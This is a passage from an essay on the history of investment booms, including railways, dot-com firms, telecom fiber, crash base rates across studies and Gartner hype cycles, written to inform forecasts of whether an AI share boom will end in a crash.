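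Other friendly sources had a financial motive. In the fall of 1845, Britain had more than two dozen railway newspapers, two of them daily, and they depended on advertisements for new companies. The *Railway Record*, one of the most respected, advertised its integrity and impartiality, but in 1846 its editor, John Robertson, sued a promoter for £12.50 owed for a "puff," a favorable item that the promoter had written and the paper had printed as its own. A clerk's testimony implied that this was routine. Most of these papers closed within months of the crash, while Mackay's book and Aytoun's story went into new editions. Later readers have therefore mostly seen the satire, although a reader in 1845 would have seen more promotion.

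### The railway boom that paid

Ten years before the Mania, Britain had another railway boom, which few people now remember. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls it giant, speculative and successful. After the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830 and made money, investors backed lines several times as long, although nobody knew whether the results from 30 miles of track would hold for 100. Share prices peaked in the spring of 1836 and then collapsed.

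Construction continued, and shareholders, who were still liable for calls, kept paying through two financial crises and a deep depression. Spending peaked at about 2 percent of GDP a year in 1838 and 1839 and totaled about £70 million by the end of 1843. Most lines cost about twice their estimates. In January 1840, investors in a large group of railways, excluding the three best, had paid in £18 million for shares worth £14.9 million.

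Good judges had doubted that the early railways would all pay. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1836 that it seemed absurd to suppose that the Great Western and the London and Southampton could both do so. By the end of 1843 both were paying well, and Mill himself later bought railway shares during the Mania. An investor with one original share in the London and Southampton had paid in £10 by June 1835, when the holding was worth £5.50. If the investor bought all the new shares offered with it and met every call, the total paid in by the end of 1843 was £95.50, and the holding was worth £172.

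The London and Southampton did better than most. Across the industry, shareholders' capital earned an average of 4.4 percent in 1843 and 5.1 percent in 1844, when investors expected at least 4 percent from a sound company. Odlyzko calls the boom a success on this basis, but concedes that shareholders waited a long time and got much less than promoters had promised. He also doesn't account for the cost of waiting, and people who couldn't pay the instalments due on their shares often sold at a heavy loss.

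The verdict also depends on the date. It looks best in 1844 and 1845, when the next boom was lifting prices. Anyone who held established railway shares from 1843 to 1850 made almost nothing, according to Campbell's index. Odlyzko reasonably blames the later losses on the lines built in the 1840s, but shareholders in the established companies that built such lines still had to pay for them.

Investors in the 1840s remembered the earlier boom well. A letter to *The Times* in September 1845 called the older railways "triumphant successes," and *The Economist* had already observed that railways were the only schemes of 1835 and 1836 to come through without disastrous losses. In effect, these investors were taking the outside view with the earlier boom as their only reference case.

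Later writers forgot the railway boom of the 1830s or got it wrong. A standard history of prices stated in 1857 that railway shares bought for £50 in the 1830s had fallen to £5 and stayed there. Charles Kindleberger explained in the 1989 edition of his history of crises that he would leave out crises "so manageable as to have no effects on the economic system." That rule suits a book about crises, but it removes the cases that a base rate needs. The 2005 edition's list of the ten biggest bubbles includes none of Britain's railway booms. Odlyzko looked through the best-known books on manias, business cycles and transport, and found only one that gave a good account of the speculation, the years of calls on shareholders and the eventual profits.

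Including the forgotten railway boom of the 1830s changes some of the base rates used to forecast AI but not others. Railway shares crashed in both the 1830s and the 1840s, so the base rate for a sharp fall in share prices stays at 100%, now based on two cases instead of one. But investors who kept paying for construction in the 1830s eventually earned a reasonable return, so the base rate of failure on that measure drops from one in one to one in two.

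## What counts of firms and investment show about the dot-com era

In May 2000, two months after technology shares peaked, a programmer named Philip Kaplan spent a holiday weekend building a website called FuckedCompany. It was modeled on the "celebrity dead pool," in which players bet on who will die next, but its players bet on which internet companies would fail. The Providence Phoenix reported that 20,000 people registered within five days. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *F'd Companies*, the book Kaplan made from the site, thousands of employees who had lost their jobs or were about to lose them sent in stories. The book mostly repeated failures that the site had already listed, as Techdirt complained in *Even Lamer Than Dead Dot Coms* (2002), so it is not independent evidence. The best-remembered target of the era's jokes was Pets.com, a pet-supply shop that advertised with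 a sock puppet, sold shares to the public in February 2000 and announced in November that it was closing.

A company got onto Kaplan's list if it was in trouble and had employees angry enough to write in. A firm with three staff that closed quietly would probably be missing, and a firm that paid its bills and stayed open had no reason to be there. Readers could learn a good deal from the list about how money was wasted, and Chief Marketer's *Loose Cannon The Silicon Valley Book of the Dead* notes that the book often gives the amount each company raised. But the list can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it doesn't show how many companies had started.

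### How many companies survived

In *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) studied companies that had sought money from a single venture capital fund, which invested in young private companies. The fund's files gave them a list that didn't depend on how the companies turned out. They started with 1,142 funding requests that the fund had received around the peak of the boom. They were left with 788 companies after dropping businesses that didn't earn their revenue online, 205 that never had a website with something for sale, and a few with missing data.

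The researchers counted a company as a survivor if, in 2004, it or a firm that had bought it still offered the service described in its plan. When a website had disappeared, they dated the closure from the Internet Archive's saved copies. They also counted companies as closed if their sites were still online but unchanged since the 1990s, along with 63 companies whose current and archived sites they couldn't open.

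By these rules, 48 percent of the companies were still operating. Stricter rules lower that figure, but not enough to support the popular impression. Other firms had bought 57 of the survivors, and some of those sales may have been rescues. Counting all 57 as closures lowers the survival rate to about 40 percent. Treating the 205 plans that never produced a working website as failures too lowers it to 32 percent.

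According to a press report quoted in *Bubble Revisionism* (skirchner, 2006), Kirsch said most people believed that just a few percent of dot-com companies had survived. If "a few" means 5 percent, the believed odds of failure were 95 to 5, while the true odds were 52 to 48. To produce that belief, people would have to be about 18 times as likely to remember a company that closed as one that survived.

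Young industries usually lose a lot of companies, so Goldfarb and colleagues compared the dot-coms with four earlier ones.

| Industry | Period | Firms closing per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-coms | 2000–2004 | 14% |
| Cars | 1900–1909 | 15% |
| Cars, during a shakeout | 1910–1911 | 21% |
| Tires | 1905–1920 | 10% |
| Tires, during a shakeout | 1921 | 30% |
| Television makers | 1950–1952 | 15% |
| Penicillin | 1943–1954 | 5.6% |

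The press report gives the dot-com failure rate as roughly 20 percent a year, which doesn't fit the paper's estimate that 53 percent of companies lasted five years. At 20 percent a year, only about a third would have.

I would not read too much into the comparison with cars and tires. A website costs much less to keep going than a factory, so an internet company could survive with hardly any customers. Only 61 of the 376 survivors ranked among the 100,000 most visited websites. The sample also comes from one fund and leaves out companies that closed before they could apply, which makes survival look a little better than it was. But the researchers found some evidence that the fund attracted weaker companies than average, which would make survival look worse.

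### The "get big fast" strategy

Many investors in the late 1990s believed that the first company to dominate an online market would keep it, and that start-ups therefore had to spend heavily to win customers before their rivals did. Webvan, an online grocer, raised about $1 billion, entered many large cities in 1999 and failed. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, published in strategy+business, contrasts Webvan with FreshDirect, which sold groceries from one site in Queens and improved its methods before trying to expand.

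Goldfarb and colleagues argue that the mistake was the strategy, and that the internet offered plenty of opportunities for smaller companies. In their account, each venture capitalist could see what the others were backing but not why. After a run of large investments, an investor with private doubts would reasonably conclude that the others knew something he didn't, and would invest too. The belief could spread because evidence against it was slow to arrive. After Christmas 1998, the press judged online shops by their sales and customer numbers. In November 1999, Julie Wainwright, the chief executive of Pets.com, predicted "a make-it-or-break-it Christmas." Online sales that season doubled or tripled, but few of the companies made a profit, and investors could no longer explain the losses as early difficulties.

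The amount a company had raised bore no measurable relation to its chance of surviving. If spending heavily had worked, the companies with the most money should have survived more often, especially since venture capitalists try to pick good companies and help run them. The sample included 138 companies that had each raised at least $3 million, and $2.92 billion in total. By the time of the study, 69 had closed, 17 had been profitable or promising enough to sell or take public, and 52 were still private. Investors had lost about 44.5 percent a year on the 86 whose outcomes were known. If the other 52 had all paid off as well as the average of the 17, the return on the whole group would have been 11.1 percent a year, which the researchers consider optimistic.

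This is fairly good evidence against the strategy of getting big fast, but weaker evidence that more small companies would have done well. A venture capitalist may close a business that can support its founder but will never repay the fund, which would hide some of the benefit of being well funded. The researchers also suspect that the strategy discouraged people from starting companies in markets that already had a big, rich competitor. They admit that their only evidence for this is the high survival rate, and companies that were never started are even harder to count than those that closed quietly.

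### Were the shares overpriced?

A company could survive and still be a terrible investment at its share price in early 2000. In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson worked out what buyers had to believe to justify those prices. Most internet companies were losing money, so the researchers generously assumed that each sector already earned the profit margins of established firms in a similar business. Even under that assumption, the shares cost 605 times yearly earnings.

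Suppose that ratio would fall to 20, still high by historical standards, over ten years. To make up for the fall, earnings would have to outgrow the investors' required return by a factor of 605/20, or about 30:

(605 / 20)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.406

The sector's earnings would therefore have had to grow by 40.6 percent a year even if investors wanted no return, and by 63.1 percent if they wanted 16 percent. Among US companies between 1951 and 1998, the fastest-growing 2 percent increased earnings by about 31 percent or more a year over ten years. The whole sector of some 400 companies would have had to grow faster than that.

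Ofek and Richardson then asked why skeptics hadn't pushed prices down. Someone who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. If half of investors think a share is worth $20 and half think it is worth $100, but the skeptics can't sell short, the price may settle near $100. Internet shares were harder to borrow than most. Betting against them was also dangerous, since a portfolio spread evenly across them once rose 64 percent in a month.

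More shareholders began selling in the spring of 2000. Founders, employees and early backers usually had to hold their shares for about six months after a company went public. Between the start of November 1999 and the end of April 2000, the value of shares released from these lock-ups rose from $70 billion to $270 billion. In March and April, an index of internet shares fell from 1,030 to 430. In the version of their paper published in 2003, Ofek and Richardson report that, in the long run after lock-ups ended, internet shares did on average as much as 33 percent worse than expected.

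The explanation has a gap. Everyone knew when the lock-ups would end, so sensible buyers should have allowed for the extra selling months earlier. The index also kept rising until March, although the releases had begun well before that. Ofek and Richardson call their own evidence circumstantial, and I think that is right for the timing of the crash. Their case that some prices were unreasonable is stronger. In December 1999 Andover.net auctioned its first public shares online. The auction cleared at $24 and the company charged $18. The price jumped to $63.38 on the first day of trading, and it is hard to see what new information buyers could have received overnight to justify the rise.

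Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, defend the prices. They object that an earlier paper, Ofek and Richardson (2002), in *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, treated future growth as if investors knew it. Uncertainty about growth makes a share more valuable, and the standard formula for a share whose dividend grows at a constant rate shows why:

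price = next year's dividend / (required return − growth rate)

A share that will pay a $1 dividend next year is worth $20 to investors who want a 10 percent return and know that the dividend will grow by 5 percent a year. If growth is equally likely to be 2 percent or 8 percent, the share is worth either $12.50 or $50, an average of $31.25. Expected growth is still 5 percent, but the price is 56 percent higher because the higher growth rate adds more value than the lower one removes. If investors later become certain that growth will be 5 percent, the price falls by 36 percent even though expected growth hasn't changed.

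In Pastor and Veronesi's own, more dramatic example, a share that costs 50 times its dividend, when investors want a 20 percent return, needs growth of 18 percent a year if growth is certain. If growth could be anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the average needed falls to 13.06 percent. But the top of that range is 19.99 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the formula gives an infinite price. Growth above 18 percent has a one-in-seven chance but accounts for nearly three-quarters of the share's value.

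They recognize that the formula fits technology companies poorly, so they use a fuller model for their main result. On March 10, 2000, Nasdaq companies were worth 8.55 times their book value (the net assets recorded in their accounts). If investors expected those companies to earn 3 percentage points a year more on book value than older companies for about 20 years, were certain of that profitability, and required an extra 3 percent return for holding shares in general, the model gives a ratio of only 4.87. Adding uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 3.38 percentage points around the expected profitability, raises the ratio to 8.55. The same uncertainty implies that prices should swing by about 47 percent a year, and the actual figure was between 41 and 47 percent. This match is the best evidence for their view, because a model without uncertainty gets both the prices and the swings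 wrong.

The model also treats the crash as a response to falling profits. Nasdaq companies' profits fell from 9 percent of book value in 1999 to −3 percent in 2000. In the model, this lowers investors' expectations enough to cut the price ratio from 6.9 to 3.4 over the year, close to the actual fall to 3.5. But the calculation only compares one December with the next, so it doesn't explain why internet shares lost more than half their value in March and April, before companies had reported most of the year's losses.

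The two pairs of economists disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mostly studied different shares. Pastor and Veronesi studied the Nasdaq, which included companies that were already profitable, such as Microsoft, Intel and Cisco. Ofek and Richardson left such companies out. Pastor and Veronesi had the most trouble justifying the share prices of Amazon and Priceline, which made sense only if investors expected the two companies to beat older ones by about 10 percentage points a year for 15 years. They also accept that some investors behaved irrationally. I think uncertainty can account for much of the Nasdaq's rise, but the prices of many pure internet companies remain very hard to defend.

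A forecaster can record the fall in prices without settling this argument, but should not treat the fall as proof that buyers were foolish. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies Pastor and Veronesi's work to AI and predicts that share prices will fall relative to earnings as AI's economic importance becomes clearer, but not when the boom will end or whether it will end badly.

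### Internet traffic and unused fiber

The most expensive mistake of the era was building too much network capacity, which had little to do with online shops. In 1998 the US Commerce Department reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that it was doubling about once a year, which was still very fast. Over three years, doubling annually multiplies traffic by 8, but doubling every 100 days multiplies it by almost 2,000. A company that planned three years ahead using the wrong figure would build about 250 times the capacity it needed.

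The claim spread much as the tulip stories did, but the people copying it were enthusiasts. Odlyzko (2010), in a message to a mailing list for network operators, traced it to executives at UUNet, a large internet carrier. They had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, and other people turned this into a claim about traffic on the whole internet. CAIDA, a group that measures the internet, thought traffic might have doubled every 90 days for a few months in 1995 and 1996. In *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko points out that *Business Week* and a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission were still repeating the claim in 2000, and that nobody produced hard data for it.

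Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut* reports that more than a dozen companies built costly networks because of such data. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes remarks to The Economist in which Odlyzko estimated that $150 billion was spent on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion on others elsewhere. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom, which owned UUNet, went bankrupt that July, after an accounting fraud as well as falling prices.

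The critics were largely right about this part of the boom. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the long-distance routes that US companies owned from those they swapped or leased, and finds too much expansion only when the swapped and leased routes are included. That weakens the claim that too many companies built along the same routes. It doesn't contradict the glut of fiber, since a company can build a sensible number of routes and still lay far too much fiber along each of them.

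Unused fiber can be useful later, unlike a failed pet shop's advertising. Suppose a network could carry 16 times its current traffic. If traffic doubled every 100 days, the network would be full in 400 days, but if it doubled every year, filling it would take four years. A company with large debts might not last that long. Buyers bought some networks cheaply from bankrupt owners, and traffic kept growing, so at least part of the fiber was used after the people who paid for it had lost their money.

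### Four outcomes in one word

"The dot-com bust" can refer to any of four outcomes, and they were very different.

| Outcome | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Nasdaq index, March 2000 to September 2002 | Fell 77% |
| Survival of companies | 788 internet companies that sought funding | 48% operating in 2004 |
| Investment | Quarterly commitments to internet venture funds, late 1999 to mid-2001 | Fell 98%, from $15.1 billion to $283 million |
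| Use | Internet traffic around the time of the crash | Roughly doubled each year |

The investment figure depends heavily on the starting point. Venture capitalists backed about 50 internet companies a quarter in early 1998 and 490 in the first quarter of 2000. By the spring of 2002 the number had fallen back to its early 1998 level, which looks more like a return to normal than the end of an industry.

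Like the Railway Mania, the dot-com era counts as a crash in share prices but not in use. The survival rate of dot-com firms is relevant to a different question, whether a customer can expect an AI start-up to still exist in five years, and it suggests the odds are close to even.

These outcomes affect one another. Start-ups raise money partly on the promise of selling shares to the public, and the number of internet companies going public fell from 44 in the third quarter of 1999 to none in the last quarter of 2000. But 59 percent of the companies in Goldfarb and colleagues' sample had reported no outside investment. Those companies could still lose customers in the crash, but they didn't depend on outside funding.

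## How often booms crash when every boom is counted

American software shares have had three great run-ups since 1928. By August 1978 they had more than doubled in two years, and they returned another 128 percent over the next two. They had doubled again by October 1992, and then returned 42 percent. In the third run-up, the only famous one, they had doubled by March 1999, kept rising for eleven months, and then fell 60 percent. Aircraft makers had four run-ups between 1939 and 1976, and none led to a crash within two years.

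Greenwood and colleagues found these cases by searching price data instead of histories. Studies like theirs decide in advance how large the rise and the later fall must be and how long each may take, then apply the same rule to every market or industry in a database. A boom that nobody wrote about is as likely to be counted as a famous one, so the recording ratio should be close to 1, at least among markets whose prices survive.

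### National stock markets

Goetzmann applied the method to 41 national stock markets between 1900 and 2014, which gave 3,514 yearly observations. In 58 of them, a market more than doubled in real value within a calendar year. By the end of the following year, four of the 58 had lost at least half their value and four had doubled again. After five years, 10 were down by at least half and 13 had at least doubled.

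The crash rates for booms were 6.9 percent after one year and 17.2 percent after five. These figures come from the paper's December 2015 revision, and other versions give different ones. For all market-years, boom or not, the rates were 2.1 and 8.5 percent. A boom roughly tripled the risk of a crash over one year and doubled it over five, but most booms didn't end in a crash.

Slower booms looked even safer. Goetzmann counted 346 cases in which a market doubled over three years. Five years later, 9.8 percent of those markets were down by half, compared with 8.4 percent of markets in general.

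That last comparison understates how often booms crash, because Goetzmann compares the price at the end of the boom with the price exactly five years later and so misses crashes that have partly reversed by then. US shares doubled in the three years to the end of 1928 and had lost 60 percent by the end of 1931, but they were only 36 percent down by the end of 1933, so the 1929 crash doesn't count. The dot-com crash doesn't count either, because US shares at the end of 2002 were only 15 percent below their level at the end of 1997.

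Goetzmann prints the yearly path of all 58 markets that doubled in one year, so anyone can recount them under other rules. The first two rows below are Goetzmann's own figures, and the rest are recounted from the same paths.

| What counts as a crash | Markets, out of 58 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Down by half after one year | 4 | 7% |
| Down by half after five years | 10 | 17% |
| Down 40% from any year-end high within two years | 14 | 24% |
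| Down by half at any year-end within five years | 16 | 28% |
| Down 40% from any year-end high within five years | 28 | 48% |

The same 58 booms can give a crash rate of 7 percent or 48 percent, depending on the rule for counting a crash. Two of the markets fell by almost exactly 40 percent, so the figures in the third and fifth rows could be slightly lower. Ordinary markets would also crash more often under the looser rules, but the published paths don't show by how much, so the 48 percent can't be compared with the 8.5 percent for all markets.

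Whether a boom appears to have ended in a crash depends heavily on when the market is measured. Of the four cases in which a market halved within a year of its boom (Argentina twice, Austria and Poland), only Poland's market was still down by half after five years. Argentina's market lost 71 percent in the year after its 1989 boom, but five years after the boom it was 31 percent above its boom-time level.

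### American industries

Greenwood and colleagues studied industries because most famous bubbles were concentrated in a few of them. To count as a run-up, an industry had to return at least 100 percent over two years, both outright and after subtracting the market's return. It also had to return at least 50 percent over five years, which excluded most rebounds from a slump. A crash was a fall of at least 40 percent from any point in the two years after the industry first met these conditions.

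"Bubbles for Fama" found 40 run-ups in the United States between 1928 and 2012, of which 21 crashed. That is a crash rate of 53 percent, compared with about 14 percent for an ordinary two-year period. In other countries, it found 107 run-ups between 1987 and 2012, of which 53 crashed.

Yet an investor who bought all 40 American industries as they qualified would have ended up roughly even. The 21 that crashed lost an average of 42 percent over two years, and the 19 that didn't crash gained an average of 46 percent:

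(21 × −42 + 19 × 46) / 40 ≈ 0

The wider stock market also returned nothing on average over those periods, so the researchers accept the economist Eugene Fama's claim that a sharp rise in an industry's stock prices doesn't predict unusually low returns. But the industries did worse than Treasury bills, which would have earned about 10 percentage points more over the two years.

A crash in this study doesn't always mean a loss. Precious metals qualified as a boom in December 1979, rose another 108 percent and then fell by 48 percent, which left a buyer 9 percent ahead after two years. A large loss can also fail to count as a crash. An industry that lost 20 percent a year for four years would end down 59 percent, but it would count as not having crashed because it would be down only 36 percent after two years. The researchers acknowledge this and say they kept the period short so that nobody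 could call a bubble in 1996 and claim to be right in 2000.

Many of the 40 cases also belong to the same boom, so they provide less evidence than 40 independent cases would. Greenwood and colleagues count each industry separately and adjust their statistical tests to compensate. A forecaster can instead gauge the amount of evidence by grouping the cases roughly by date. The 21 crashes fall into eight waves: 1928–29, 1936–37, 1961, 1968, 1972, 1979–80, 1999–2000 and 2007–08. The run-ups that didn't crash add about ten more waves, the largest being six industries between 1965 and 1967. Eight waves out of 18 is 44 percent, close to the 53 percent for individual industries, but the standard 95 percent confidence interval is 25 to 66 percent. With 40 independent cases, it would have been 37 to 67 percent.

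Other details of a run-up help predict how it ends. Industries that crashed were more likely than the others to have had rising volatility, heavy share issuance, prices that accelerated toward the end, and newer companies outperforming older ones. Fast sales growth did not distinguish the two groups in the United States. Testing many characteristics on 40 cases will produce some patterns by luck, so Greenwood and colleagues corrected for this. At least five characteristics still predicted returns after the correction, and some of them, including volatility and share issuance, also worked abroad.

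### One market over 232 years

*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) uses a monthly price index of 100 large American companies. It defines a crash as a fall that erases the whole gain of the preceding boom, which means a fall of 33 percent after a 50 percent rise, or 50 percent after a doubling.

| Rise over three years | Windows | Fully reversed after five years | Same gain again after five years |
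|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 394 | 50 | 144 |
| 75% or more | 158 | 29 | 30 |
| 100% or more | 65 | 10 | 7 |

A new three-year window starts every month, so one boom is counted many times. If the market is flat for years, doubles in twelve months and then goes flat again, 25 windows will contain the whole rise and show a doubling. If all booms were like this, the 65 windows in the last row would represent fewer than three booms. Goetzmann and colleagues give counts instead of percentages for this reason, and warn that odds calculated from so few overlapping cases "should be treated as anecdote, not evidence."

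They are less careful in their summary, where they write that booms led to further booms more often than to full reversals at every threshold and over nearly every period. But for doublings, they counted more reversals than further doublings after five years. At the 50 percent threshold, they also counted more reversals after one year, when 23 windows had reversed and only 14 had gained another 50 percent.

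Like Goetzmann's earlier paper, this one appears to compare prices at the end of each period. After 12-month falls of 30 percent or more, 13 windows showed a further 30 percent fall after one year, but only six did after five years. A count of every such fall along the way could not have shrunk, so this paper probably also misses crashes that reversed within five years.

The more useful part of the paper tests Greenwood and colleagues' findings on older prices. The Cowles Commission, an early center of economic research, had collected monthly returns for 68 American industries from 1871 to 1938. Using almost the same definition of a run-up, Goetzmann and colleagues found 52 booms in this data, compared with 48 in modern data from 1926 to 2024. In both sets, average prices roughly leveled off after the boom. The two periods overlap by about twelve years, including the boom of the late 1920s,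 so the test isn't wholly independent. But most of the older data comes from decades that Greenwood and colleagues never examined.

Goetzmann and colleagues don't report what share of the 52 booms crashed, so the replication supports the finding about average returns more firmly than it supports the 53 percent crash rate. They do say that both a crash and a second boom were much more likely than usual after an industry had doubled in a year. Greenwood and colleagues, by contrast, found that a further rise of 40 percent became less likely after very high returns.

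If a boom is only a sign that an industry has become volatile, a forecaster should give more weight than usual to both very good and very bad outcomes. If Greenwood and colleagues are right, only the very bad outcomes deserve more weight. The two studies measured booms and their aftermath over different periods, which may explain why they disagree, but neither has enough cases to settle the question.

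### Lists of technologies

Two studies from late 2026 started from technologies instead of prices. The larger, Gildea's review of nearly 800 technologies, found three busts in every four construction booms. The summary by Warren and Gildea names British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s among the busts. The median fall of 58 percent applies only to the busts, not to all 200 or so booms.

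The summary doesn't explain how Gildea chose the 800 technologies or what counted as a boom or a bust. Starting with 800 technologies is far better than starting with a list of famous manias, because most of the 800 presumably never had a boom. But somebody still had to notice each boom, and share prices are hard to find for much of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A researcher who relies on written histories will find the bicycle crash more easily than a construction boom that paid its investors 5 percent a year. If booms that ended in busts were twice as likely to reach the list as booms that ended quietly, the true bust rate would be 60 percent instead of 75.

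Another count gives nearly the same result. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a study of 51 innovations from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, of which 37, or 73 percent, led to bubbles. The agreement is less impressive because the two lists are not independent. Any list of major innovations since 1800 will include many of the same ones, and researchers studying them will read many of the same histories.

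Deutsche Bank studied far fewer technologies. According to 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), a Chinese financial website's report whose title asks whether a large fall in AI shares is near, the bank's analysts examined 19 technologies over more than 200 years, from railways to electricity and semiconductors. They looked for five warning signs in share prices and found three of them in AI:

- The leading shares have doubled in two years.
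- They have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50 percent over the same period.
- Their price is more than 1.5 times its 20-year average, relative to earnings smoothed over the business cycle.

The two missing signs are a wide gap between the largest of the leading companies and the rest, and a doubling of the number of companies that qualify as leaders within three years.

In past cycles with three signs, the median fall from peak to trough was 67 percent. This figure measures how far prices fell, not how often they crashed, so it isn't a forecast. The report gives no crash rate for the 19 technologies. It also doesn't give the number of cycles with three signs, which can't have been more than 19 and may have been only a handful.

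The bank's list probably over-represents successful technologies, because one that attracted a fortune and then disappeared would be unlikely to appear beside electricity and semiconductors. Failed technologies may well have had worse crashes. On the other hand, a peak-to-trough fall is measured between the worst possible pair of dates in each cycle, and counting only cycles with several warning signs selects the most extreme booms.

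Press coverage made the findings sound more urgent than the analysts did. *Achtung* ("Watch out"; Werther, 2026), an article in a German investors' magazine, ran under a headline about enormous warning signals, although the summary beneath it added that there was no panic. 中金在线 quotes the analysts as saying that history didn't point to an automatic shakeout in the near term. They thought a recession or a shortage of funding had usually set off earlier shakeouts, and they expected neither soon.

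### Why the answers run from 7 to 75 percent

| Study | Booms counted | What counts as a crash | Share that crashed | Ordinary period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goetzmann | 58 national markets that doubled in a year | Down by half after one year | 7% | 2% |
| Same | Same | Down by half after five years | 17% | 8.5% |
| Greenwood and colleagues | 40 US industries that doubled in two years and far outran the market | 40% fall from any point within two years | 53% | About 14% |
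| Goetzmann and colleagues | 65 overlapping windows in which the US market doubled in three years | Whole gain gone after five years | 15% | Not given |
| Warren and Gildea | About 200 technology booms that needed construction | A "bust," with a median fall of 58% within three years of the peak | 75% | Not given |
| Deutsche Bank | 19 technologies | Not given, but a median fall of 67% in cycles with three warning signs | Not given | Not given |

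Much of the gap between the first and third rows comes from differing definitions of a crash. Applying a rule like Greenwood and colleagues' (a 40 percent fall from any high within two years) to Goetzmann's 58 markets raises their crash rate from 7 to 24 percent. The rate would probably rise further with monthly prices, which show falls that year-end prices miss.

The rest of that gap comes mostly from the difference between a market and an industry. Suppose one industry makes up 30 percent of a stock market, about the share Deutsche Bank gives for AI among America's 100 largest companies. If the industry falls 60 percent and the rest of the market doesn't move, the market falls 18 percent. Investors in the industry have suffered a severe crash, but none of these studies would count the market's fall as a crash. The size of the run-up also contributes to the gap, because the industries had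 to beat the market by 100 percentage points to qualify, and smaller run-ups crashed much less often.

Going from 53 to 75 percent is harder to explain without Gildea's definitions. He allows three years instead of two, which gives prices more time to fall. He also measures the fall from the peak, and nobody can identify a peak until it has passed. In the American industries that crashed, prices rose by another 30 percent on average between the date they qualified as run-ups and the peak. For an investor who bought on the earlier date, a 58 percent fall from such a peak means a loss of about 45 percent:

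1.30 × (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.55

The choice of cases could explain the remainder. Booms that require construction may be more dangerous than others, since a railway or a power station takes years to build and its owners can't easily stop halfway. It is equally possible that busts were easier to find. One could test this by applying Greenwood and colleagues' rule to only those of Gildea's 200 booms that have continuous share prices. If the rate stayed near 75 percent, construction would be the more likely explanation.

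Until someone does that, the 53 percent figure is the best supported of these rates for a single industry whose shares have doubled in two years and risen far more than the market. Its definitions are public, and the foreign data produced nearly the same rate, although many of the foreign booms were part of the same worldwide booms as the domestic ones. The figure doesn't apply to a whole stock market, a single company, or a technology whose shares have risen more slowly.

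### What price records leave out

Price databases also have survivorship problems, most of which make crashes look rarer than they were. Goetzmann and colleagues point out that the American market grew from obscurity to world dominance and survived a civil war and two world wars. Someone who studied pre-revolutionary Russian shares would draw different conclusions about how often markets recover.

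Goetzmann's earlier paper deals with this better than most. When a government is known to have seized a market's companies, he records a loss of 99 percent, as he does for Poland, whose market had doubled over the three years to 1938. That keeps failed markets in the data, but some of the resulting crashes came from war or revolution rather than overexcited investors. Half of his markets also come from a database of countries with continuous records from 1900 to 2014, and a country with an unbroken record is likely to have had a fairly lucky century.

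Greenwood and colleagues used a scheme published in 1997 to sort companies into industries, with share prices going back to 1926. An industry that boomed in the 1920s and then vanished may have no category of its own, in which case its companies are spread across other categories and the boom isn't counted. The study also leaves out industries with fewer than ten companies, which could exclude some very young technologies.

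Price studies, however, can only count booms in shares that people traded. Even a perfect database of share prices would miss Cleveland's arc-lighting companies, whose shares hardly traded. If privately funded booms tend to be quieter, the crash rate among listed companies will be higher than the rate among all technologies that attracted a rush of investment.

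## Hype cycles and the speed of adoption

Since 1995 the research company Gartner has published charts that place dozens of new technologies, including those without traded shares, on a curve known as the hype cycle. The curve climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations," falls into a "trough of disillusionment," and then rises more gently to a "plateau of productivity." Gartner (2024) announced in August 2024 that generative AI had passed the peak. Anyone who trusts the curve would expect a slump and then a recovery.

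### What the curve measures

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) explains that the company's charts then plotted a technology's "visibility" against its maturity. Gartner's more recent charts label the vertical axis "expectations," which is a different quantity. A product that newspapers ridicule every week is highly visible, even if people expect little from it.

The analysts agree on each technology's position in the cycle. Early on, they go mostly by how much hype it attracts, and later they give more weight to performance and adoption. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, they also look at stock market activity, media mentions and enquiries from clients. Each technology has its own scale, so a minor networking method may get much less attention at its peak than a famous product gets in its trough. Linden and Fenn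 give no formula for turning these signs into a position, so it is hard for an outsider to check where the analysts have placed a technology.

Gartner draws the curve first and then picks a point on it for each technology, so the chart cannot show one that climbs steadily into general use. Linden and Fenn deal with such cases by listing exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough, "phoenix" technologies go around the cycle repeatedly, and "ghosts" stay in the trough for years. Linden and Fenn also say that a normal technology takes five to eight years, while Gartner's Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that a cycle can last 10 to 30. With so many exceptions and such a wide range of timings, hardly any technology's history could count as evidence against the model.

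### Testing the cycle

*Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examined Gartner's charts for the energy industry from 2003 to 2009, which contained 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it), it compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. Steinert and Leifer concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to adopt an explicit mathematical model.

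Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's records and also found inconsistencies. But they used the same 46 technologies and three test cases, so the two papers amount to one test. Three technologies from one industry are enough to cast doubt on Gartner's method, but far too few to estimate how often technologies go through the cycle.

The technology investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's main yearly charts for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He counted more than 200 technologies, over 50 of which appeared in only one year. Only a handful moved along the curve roughly as predicted.

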